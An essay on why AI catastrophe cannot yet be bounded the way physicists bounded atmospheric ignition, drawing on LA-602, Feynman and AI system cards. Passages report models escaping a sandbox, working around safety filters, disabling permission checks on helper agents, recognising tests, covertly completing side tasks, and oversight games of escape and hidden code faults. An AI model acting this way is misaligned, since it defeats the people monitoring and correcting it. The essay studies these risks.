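# Ruling out AI catastrophe without a theory that gives a safety margin

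## What it takes to rule out a catastrophe

Ruling out a catastrophe means showing that it cannot happen, or that its probability is below a stated figure. Judging that it seems unlikely is not enough. Engineers and physicists can sometimes rule out a disaster because they know how it would happen and can calculate how far current conditions are from those that would cause it. Nobody has a theory that allows this calculation for the catastrophes people worry about in artificial intelligence, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, or AI systems escaping human control with no clear way to regain it.

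People usually compare this problem to one faced by the designers of the atomic bomb, who had to ask whether an explosion could set the atmosphere alight. The answer depends on whether nitrogen nuclei fusing in very hot air release energy faster than the hot gas loses it as radiation. If the loss is always larger, the reaction dies out. The physicists Konopinski, Teller and Marvin found that it is always larger, as Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* recounts. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". Both rates have the same units, so the ratio is a plain number, and ignition becomes possible when it falls to 1.

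Statements about AI models are worded differently. METR (2026), which tests models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Its verdict on whether the model could fully automate AI research and development was "uncertain, but think it's unlikely". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) at "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests that had left it less certain. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again put that risk at "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the company's argument at length, rests on claims graded "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely".

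A great deal of testing supports the terms "very low" and "low", but nobody can calculate how much safety was lost between one and the other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general condition of the field. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, while computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

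### Bounds, estimates and margins

A bound is a value that a quantity has been shown not to exceed, whereas an estimate is someone's best guess at the quantity, and such guesses can differ widely. Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, gives four estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. The manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000 and NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300. NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. None of these figures is a bound, and the highest is two thousand times the lowest.

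The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he says "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". A percentage would be easier to dispute than a vague assurance. But it would still be an estimate unless the company could show that the true probability was no higher, which would require a theory to calculate from.

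A bound can settle a question even when the true value is unknown. Suppose a bridge has room for ten lorries and no lorry weighs more than 40 tonnes. The load then never exceeds 400 tonnes. If the bridge can carry 1,200 tonnes, lorries will not overload it, whether the real load on a given afternoon is 30 tonnes or 250. Whether a bound rules out overloading depends on whether it is below what the bridge can carry, not on how close it is to the real load.

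The safety margin is how far a system is from the point where catastrophe becomes possible, expressed as a quantity that someone can calculate or measure. Here it is at least 800 tonnes, or a factor of three. Feynman uses the same example, explaining that engineers may build a bridge to stand three times its intended load to allow for excess weight, unforeseen loads and hidden flaws in the material.

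Feynman brought up bridges because NASA officials had misused the term "safety factor". On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. A bridge's design has likewise failed if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, even if the bridge is still standing.

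The officials had units and a measured fraction, but they lacked a governing theory, meaning a well-tested theory that covers every process relevant to the catastrophe and predicts when it would occur. NASA instead used a fitted curve, which assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the rubber, an exponent chosen to match data on a similar material. Actual measurements differed from the curve by as much as a factor of two in either direction. The strength of the gas stream also depended on unpredictable holes in the surrounding putty. The "one third" figure was therefore the worst result from a few past flights and set no limit for the next.

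When a theory exists but some of its inputs are uncertain, we can use conservative assumptions, which err towards danger, such as treating every lorry as full. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition made what they called "rather extravagant assumptions" about how readily nitrogen reacts, and still found that energy losses would exceed the energy produced (quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*). If a calculation errs towards danger at every uncertain step and still finds no catastrophe, correcting those steps can only widen the safety margin.

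AI developers also speak of being conservative, but in a different sense. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It has therefore "conservatively treated" recent models as if they could, and applies the matching safeguards. This is prudent, but the assumption is used to decide on safeguards, not to calculate a safety margin. Anthropic does use the phrase "wider safety margin" in the Fable 5.1 system card, where it means that automatic filters block some harmless requests in order to catch more harmful ones. That margin doesn't measure how far the model is from causing a catastrophe.

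### What there is to measure in an AI system

A model is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output, such as a prediction, a paragraph or a piece of code. Most current models learn from data, so nobody writes out their behaviour rule by rule. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers in response to examples. General-purpose models have billions or trillions of these numbers. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. This is a large part of the reason AI has no counterpart to the physicists' energy balance.

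Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights the international report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but they can do this for very few other facts about the model.

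A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. Anthropic runs one made up of multiple-choice questions on virology, some with images. Human experts averaged 0.22 on it, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Nobody knows how to convert that score into the chance that a novice using the model could produce a virus. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies had the same problem in 2025. The companies' tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices building biological weapons, and they released the models with extra safeguards.

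An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what agents do, and its companion report on risk management counts agents as a rapidly growing source of risk. An agent's action space is the set of all actions it can take. Anyone can list the legal moves open to a chess program, but nobody can list every action open to an agent that writes and runs its own software on a machine with internet access. Developers shrink the action space by sandboxing, which means cutting off the network or parts of the file system. The agent may still be able to take actions they meant to block, though. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw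 in its sandbox and read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

### Four questions for any bounding argument

A bounding argument starts from a quantity that stays within a bound and concludes that catastrophe cannot happen or is less likely than a stated figure. People have proposed quite different quantities for AI, including training compute and test scores. The same four questions apply to each quantity.

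1. What quantity has the bound? For the bridge it is weight. The answer should be something a person could measure or calculate, and "risk" by itself rarely qualifies.

2. What is the linking premise? This is the claim that catastrophe cannot happen as long as the quantity stays within its bound. A limit on weight protects a bridge from overloading and from nothing else. A flood that washes out the foundations will bring it down with a single bicycle on the deck. For AI this question tends to be the hard one, since several quantities are easy enough to limit and very hard to tie to harm.

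3. Who can check that premise? Any structural engineer can redo the arithmetic for a bridge. AI developers hold much of the relevant evidence themselves. METR worked from access to the model through its programming interface and some information from Anthropic, and Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. A check can also go out of date. Aircraft software stays frozen after certification, whereas developers keep retraining AI systems and connecting them to new tools. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts this among the reasons why ordinary engineering assurance does not carry over whole to AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

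4. How does the argument fail, and would anyone notice? An inspector can see a cracked beam. Engineers could see the eroded seals too, and officials took them for reassurance. With AI the warning may never appear. Models now more often tell a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks unnoticed, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

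### Unseen, rare and impossible

"It has never failed", "it hardly ever fails" and "it cannot fail" are different claims that need different evidence, but people mistake one for another without noticing.

The fact that nobody has seen a failure doesn't rule out a future one. The Shuttle flew with eroded seals and came back, and NASA took each return as a reason to accept the same risk again. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next".

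Estimating how rare a failure is requires counting the opportunities for failure as well as the failures. Feynman did this for the space shuttle's main engines, which had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen of the identified problems appeared in the first half of that running time. Engineers had fixed many of the causes, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine fires for about 500 seconds per mission, which gives roughly a 1 in 500 chance of failure per engine per mission. Management's figure of 1 in 100,000 implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. Feynman pointed out that establishing a rate that low would take an "inordinate number of tests", and NASA had run nowhere near that many.

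Rare events also add up. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission controls, or starting helper agents with their permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A rate of 0.01% would mean a hundred such cases in a million outputs. The same monitoring found no instances of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) or long-running strategic deception. The system card that reports these results does not rule out any of these behaviours, and monitoring could not have ruled them out, because it counts only the cases it detects.

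A claim that failure is impossible covers every case, including those nobody has tried. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a similar distinction between keeping losses below a tolerable probability and claiming that a system will avoid losses in every foreseen state. The second claim holds only relative to the assumptions and the description of the system behind it. No run of successes can prove such a claim, since a single counterexample would still refute it. It has to be supported by a theory or a proof, and it doesn't cover anything the theory leaves out. Konopinski, Teller and Marvin could argue from an energy balance, but even they wrote only that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

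## How physicists bounded the risk of igniting the atmosphere

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller dated LA-602, their Los Alamos report on atmospheric ignition, 14 August 1946. Trinity, the first nuclear test, had taken place in New Mexico thirteen months earlier, so the report can't have reassured anyone beforehand. The calculations behind it go back to the summer of 1942.

In July of that year a small group of theorists met at Berkeley, California. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. They were discussing whether the heat of a fission bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, could start fusion, which releases energy by merging light ones. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, which Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the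 End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head Los Alamos, went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Konopinski later made what Bethe called much better calculations at Los Alamos.

Accounts differ on how firm the conclusion was by the time of Trinity. Bethe told Horgan that it was "absolutely clear". Physics Today points out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not call ignition impossible. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to present its risk as smaller.

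### The energy balance

Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the air, and its nuclei break up more easily than oxygen's. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can rearrange into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). This releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), about four million times the energy a carbon atom releases when it burns.

Such collisions are hard to produce because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) estimates that two nitrogen nuclei need about 8.6 MeV to get close enough to fuse. Slower nuclei can still fuse by quantum tunnelling, but the chance falls steeply as their energy drops.

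A nuclear fire would spread if the alpha particles heated the surrounding nitrogen enough to cause further fusion. The authors therefore calculated how fast each nitrogen nucleus in hot air would, on average, gain energy from the reaction:

gain = ½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre of air, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy released per reaction. The cross section, σ, is the target area one nucleus presents to another, so a larger σ means more frequent reactions. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature. The factor of one half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

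Energy leaves the hot air mainly through its electrons. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. To find the rate of loss, the physicists first calculated the electrons' temperature. The electrons settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it, and this is much lower than the temperature of the nuclei. The physicists then compared the energy loss with the gain at each temperature.

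The loss was larger at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose. The physicists called it "disquieting" that the safety factor drops to about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, in a passage Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. Physicists often state temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb of the time would heat the surrounding air to roughly one million degrees.

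### Exaggerating the danger on purpose

Nobody had measured the reaction cross section, which was the largest gap in the calculation. The physicists took the geometric area of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10^-24 square centimetres), and assumed that every collision within that area caused a reaction. In one version they kept the value at 2 barns for all energies, as if electrical repulsion made no difference to slow nuclei. In the other they reduced it at low energies, because slow nuclei must tunnel through that repulsion to react.

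They treated the energy release in the same way. Two nitrogen nuclei can also turn into oxygen and carbon, which releases less energy, but the physicists counted 17.7 MeV for every reaction. They left out one possible reaction that releases more, partly as a gamma ray, because reactions of that type are rare and the gamma ray would carry its energy away from the fire. They described their general policy as "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

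Using 2 barns as an upper limit for the cross section σ made the calculated safety factor of 1.6 a lower bound, even though the true cross section was unknown. The gain is proportional to σ, so any true value below 2 barns makes the gain smaller than calculated and the safety factor larger. A best guess of half a barn would have given a safety factor of about 6.4 at the same extreme temperature. But the true cross section could have been higher than the guess, and then the true safety factor would have been lower than 6.4 by an unknown amount.

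The method works only if nuclei cannot react more readily than the assumed upper limit. Nuclei sometimes react far more readily at particular energies than their size would suggest, an effect called resonance. Bethe considered this the greatest danger in making such estimates at low energies. He argued that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten short of sustaining itself. Wiescher calls the 1946 cross section a crude estimate that was "most likely" a reliable upper limit, which is a fair description of what could be known at the time.

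In the 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion with an accelerator built for the purpose. Alexander Zucker, a young scientist there, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why the data mattered. Physics Today reports that nitrogen nuclei turned out to fuse less readily than the geometric cross section implies.

The physicists also had to consider reactions other than nitrogen with nitrogen. An explosion at sea could throw up steam and so add hydrogen to the air, but they expected the cross section for hydrogen nuclei hitting nitrogen to be only about 1 barn. Particles released by the first reactions might also cause others, but the measured cross sections for neutrons and alpha particles striking nitrogen peaked at only about an eighth of a barn.

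Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, tested more extreme assumptions in 1975, after a magazine article had revived the fear. Batzel, its director, reported a computer calculation that used five times the geometric cross section at energies above the repulsion barrier, and ten to a thousand times the measured cross sections for all the other reactions. The simulated explosion released 375 megatons of energy in a small fraction of a microsecond. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and Trinity released about a fiftieth of one.) The air cooled quickly by radiation, so the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the initial blast. They stopped even though, on the 1946 energy balance alone, a fivefold increase in the cross section would have pushed the lowest safety factor well below 1.

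### How much air a bomb would have to heat

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere only by heating a sphere of air at least 57 metres in radius, or about 775,000 cubic metres. An alpha particle from the nitrogen reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so most of these particles would escape a smaller hot region before sharing their energy.

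Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that at most 1% would be available, because a fission bomb loses most of its energy as radiation. That raises the requirement to more than a hundred million kilograms, compared with the roughly one kilogram that underwent fission at Trinity. The paper also warned that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous for its size, because burning deuterium (heavy hydrogen) puts less of its energy into radiation.

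Enlarging the hot region to hold in the alpha particles would also increase the energy lost through X-rays. X-rays mostly escape a small pocket of hot air without hitting anything, but in a large one they collide with hot electrons on the way out and pick up energy from them, through a form of Compton scattering. The report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that this extra loss would make a chain reaction in air "impossible" even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

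The physicists were less confident on the last page, where they acknowledged a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going in the atmosphere. They thought it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could spread, but they wanted more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". They also pointed out that a fire that died within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination. Their energy balance rules out a fire that keeps spreading, but not those effects.

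### Three in a million, or impossible

The most famous number in this story comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. It does not appear in LA-602. According to the passage reproduced by Inside Science, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had proved greater than "approximately three in one million". Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower and that the work continued. Tegmark's "Compton constant" is named after this threshold.

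There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations attributed to Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had kept worrying because he had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's.

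When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He had been more careful thirty years earlier, when Time quoted him telling the Senate's atomic energy committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In his 1946 article he wrote that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but that any improved bomb would need its own detailed calculation before a test. He also acknowledged that some scientists might see a remote chance that theoretical physics was wrong on some point that mattered.

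In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller said that later measurements and calculations had lowered the odds of ignition from "one in a million" to "none at all, call it one in many trillions". He seems to have meant these as figures of speech.

Bethe's account fits the surviving calculation better than Buck's does. LA-602 compares two rates of energy flow, and that comparison involves no one-in-a-million chance event. The physicists could still have made a mistake in the theory, the ceilings or the arithmetic, and it would have been sensible in 1942 to ask how probable that was. The report gives no estimate of that probability, and "simply impossible" holds only if there was no such mistake.

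### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, physicists working with the same nuclear theory underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

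The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and they supposedly expected only lithium-6 to contribute, but lithium-7 in fact produced large amounts of tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Nielsen (2026) gives this explanation alongside the nitrogen calculation in *Which Future?*, and is glad that the physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen.

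Bates and Chadwick (2024), of Los Alamos, call that explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Modern computer codes at the laboratory show that lithium-7 did not add much to the yield. Because this contradicted a story repeated even in the laboratory's own documents, they asked colleagues at Livermore for an independent check, which gave similar results.

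The old explanation was plausible because physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test estimated one route to tritium at 50 thousandths of a barn. By July a Los Alamos report had put tritium production at 325 thousandths, more than six times as much. But Bates and Chadwick suspect that the prediction was wrong because of other weaknesses in the calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme pressure and heat, and think the real reason "may never be fully understood".

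The Bravo designers had a sound governing theory, yet their prediction was off by more than a factor of two, and seventy years later nobody can say for certain where the error lay. An error of the same size in the dangerous direction would have reduced the ignition calculation's lowest safety factor from 1.6 to below 1. The two calculations had different aims, though. The Bravo designers were predicting what their bomb would do, so an error could go either way. LA-602 used worst-case inputs, which guarded against a poorly known cross section but not against a mistaken equation or an overlooked reaction.

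### What made the bound possible

The calculation rests on conservation of energy. A fire that loses more energy than it produces must cool, whatever the details of the explosion. Energy conservation is the argument's linking premise, and physicists had tested it for a century in settings unrelated to bombs. It also allows a check that hardly depends on reaction rates. Batzel calculated that if all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned completely and the heat stayed there, the air would settle at less than 1.5 keV, or about 17 million degrees, with more than 99% of the energy in radiation. An energy of 1.5 keV is several thousand times lower than the 8.6 MeV that two nitrogen nuclei need to overcome their repulsion.

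Each uncertain input also had a worst-case value, and the physicists knew which direction was worse. A larger cross section or energy release per reaction always means more heat, so they could exaggerate the danger by using the highest value of each. This would not have worked if raising an input could have made ignition either more or less likely, depending on the others.

The third requirement was a complete list of the processes that could add energy. Air contains few kinds of nuclei, and nuclear physics limits what they can turn into, so physicists could check the candidates one by one. This was still the least secure part of the argument, and "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left open the possibility of a "less simple mode of burning." In the 1970s the physicist J. R. McNally proposed another route, a chain in which alpha particles react with nitrogen and oxygen. Livermore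 could check it against published measurements. Batzel reported that the cross sections were more than ten times too small to keep such a chain going, even if something could make the air hot enough.

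## What existing theory can predict about AI

AI researchers have quantitative laws, some of which predict measurements closely. The most successful ones predict a model's average error. But a safety margin would require a law about particular dangerous abilities, or about what an AI system does with them.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. It gives each candidate word a probability. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.14 gives a loss of about 2. Developers average the loss over a large body of text that the model did not see in training.

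A scaling law relates the average loss to the resources that went into the model. In its simplest form it is a power law:

loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to measurements. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for dataset size and model size, each with its own constants. The law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a developer can fit it to small models and extend it to a large one.

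If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A million times the compute cuts the loss in half. Bengio and colleagues report that the relationship between scale and performance has held over a millionfold range of model sizes, and that companies use it to decide on very large investments.

They also call scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", which may break down at untested scales. The exponent b has to be measured. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the geometry of the data, the structure of the task and the training method, but according to Simon and colleagues, no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents. NASA's curve for seal erosion was also a power law with a fitted exponent. Scaling laws fit their data much better and over a far wider range, but they have the same weakness. Without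 an explanation of the exponent, nobody can say where the power law will stop holding.

### From average error to particular abilities

Even a perfect prediction of the loss would leave out most of what matters for safety, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one word in a million of the test text concerns growing viruses, and the loss on those words falls from 10 to 0 between one model and the next. The new model has mastered the subject, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00001, too little to notice on a graph.

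*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described the loss as an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, and on some of those, still larger models did better again. Performance is more regular across broad areas such as language understanding and code generation, where Bengio and colleagues find that it tends to improve by a predictable amount with each tenfold increase in compute. But technical gains don't always bring matching gains in practical value. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

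Small models are a good guide to some properties of large ones. One such property is the best learning rate, the setting for how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers. A bad choice can waste an expensive training run. Theorists worked out how to rescale a network so that the best learning rate stays almost the same as the network gets wider, so developers can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This is a success for theory, but it doesn't predict what the large model will be able to do.

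A simple game shows why abilities are harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs that play a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to leave the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16. They compared each model's skill at the game with its general ability. The weakest models all played about equally badly. Above some level of general ability, skill rose roughly in a straight line until models found the winning strategy and could not improve further.

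If a dangerous ability follows the same pattern, weak models will all score about equally low on tests for it. Forecasters can't tell from those scores how much more general ability a model needs before scores start to rise. They can extrapolate a trend once a few models have passed that point, but by then the ability has begun to appear.

### The forecasting record

In practice, people forecast AI by extending trends in test scores and adding judgement. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised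 revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

The least accurate forecast was about mathematics research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd also writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

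Part of Todd's explanation is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. A theory that explained the trend might have settled the question, but forecasters had none and could only wait for more data.

Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an especially rapid route to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of its pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in. The estimate also depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February.

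Predicting the pace of a new technology to within a factor of two is respectable for a forecast. But these forecasts were all best guesses, not limits. A government that had treated the survey's estimate of 2054 as a safe date would probably have been wrong by decades.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. If they could explain a model completely, they could check whether it had the mechanisms that a dangerous ability requires, instead of inferring the ability from an average.

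Anthropic's interpretability team long worked towards such an explanation by breaking networks into understandable components and describing how they interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and the team's newer tools, which translate internal activity into text, are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The pressure to have something usable soon has also grown, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar move away from "ambitious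 reverse-engineering" at Google DeepMind.

Anyone with access to a network, such as its developer, can record every number in it at every step of training. Simon and colleagues argue that networks are still hard to understand because their parts interact in huge numbers, and the effect of one depends on many others. Individual units (neurons) can also be hard to interpret. One neuron in an early image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks have fewer neurons than concepts to represent, so they pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, an idea known as superposition. To study such a network, researchers first have to separate these concepts, usually by training a second model that approximates the first.

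Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He attributes the muddle in that early image model mostly to flaws in its design and to weak tools. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of them easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of internal numbers.

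If that is right, interpretability researchers are much closer to a full list of a model's parts than most of the field believed. They would still need to work out what the parts do together in untested situations. The Los Alamos physicists knew what air was made of, but they also needed the energy balance to show that a fusion reaction in it would die out.

### The Compton constant

Tegmark's "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI, is the most direct attempt at a number like the one Compton gave for igniting the atmosphere. He and his co-authors Engels, Baek and Kantamneni note that safety standards for aircraft and nuclear reactors are numerical, while experts are guessing about AI, with some calling the risk of losing control negligible and others calling loss of control the default outcome. They also give Compton's figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times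 the number in Buck's interview.

Engels and colleagues don't calculate a value for the constant. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to outwit another that is supposed to catch or judge it. From the results they gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the watching model has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the watcher's chance of winning is

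p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give a watcher a 50% chance of winning, and a watcher rated 400 points lower wins 1 time in 11. The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, taken from a public chatbot ranking, and fitted straight lines. They extended the lines to estimate how often weaker models would successfully supervise a system 400 points above them in general ability. The estimates ranged from 9.4% to 51.7%, depending on the game. The highest is close to chance, because a watcher guessing at random in that game would win half the time.

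The extrapolation behind these percentages assumes that the lines never level off, although skill at the counting game did, and that the games resemble real attempts to escape control. In one game, a model role-plays an escape and a third language model decides whether it succeeded. A real escape could be much harder. In another, a model hides faults in short programs, and people often find these faults obvious. Real attacks could be much harder to spot. The errors can therefore go in either direction, and nobody knows which is larger. The physicists' figure of 2 barns was also crude, but the direction of its error was known.

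Engels and colleagues are open about most of this. They hope that more realistic games will one day give an estimate of the Compton constant, and they show how such an estimate could be used. If society faces the same risk p of permanently losing control once every interval τ, the chance of still being in control after a time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

With a 10% annual risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to one half in about six and a half years, and with a 1% annual risk it takes 69 years. The arithmetic is sound for any annual risk p, but the value of p would still come from the games.

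### How AI theory compares with the ignition calculation

Simon and colleagues expect deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to acquire a theory comparable to mechanics in physics. They call it "learning mechanics" and list rigorous foundations for AI safety among its goals. They already have exact solutions for simplified networks and approximations that become exact as layers grow infinitely wide.

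One of their examples has a threshold that can be calculated. Training is like a ball moving down into a valley, where height is the loss and the sharpness, λ, measures how steeply the sides curve. A training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηλ). If λ is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments where every step uses all the training data, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays near it, and theorists can largely explain why. The ratio of 2/η to λ is a plain number that becomes critical at 1, like the physicists' safety factor, but it measures whether training is stable, and nobody has found a similar ratio for whether the trained model is dangerous.

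The ignition bound depended on conservation of energy, a law that physicists had tested elsewhere and that connected the quantity they calculated to the catastrophe. AI theory fails this condition because it has no such law. Deep learning has conservation laws, but they don't limit what the finished model can do. When training moves in very small steps, certain combinations of the numbers in neighbouring layers of a network stay constant, for reasons of symmetry similar to those behind conservation of energy. Lower loss generally goes with greater ability, but no tested law rules out catastrophe above a certain loss.

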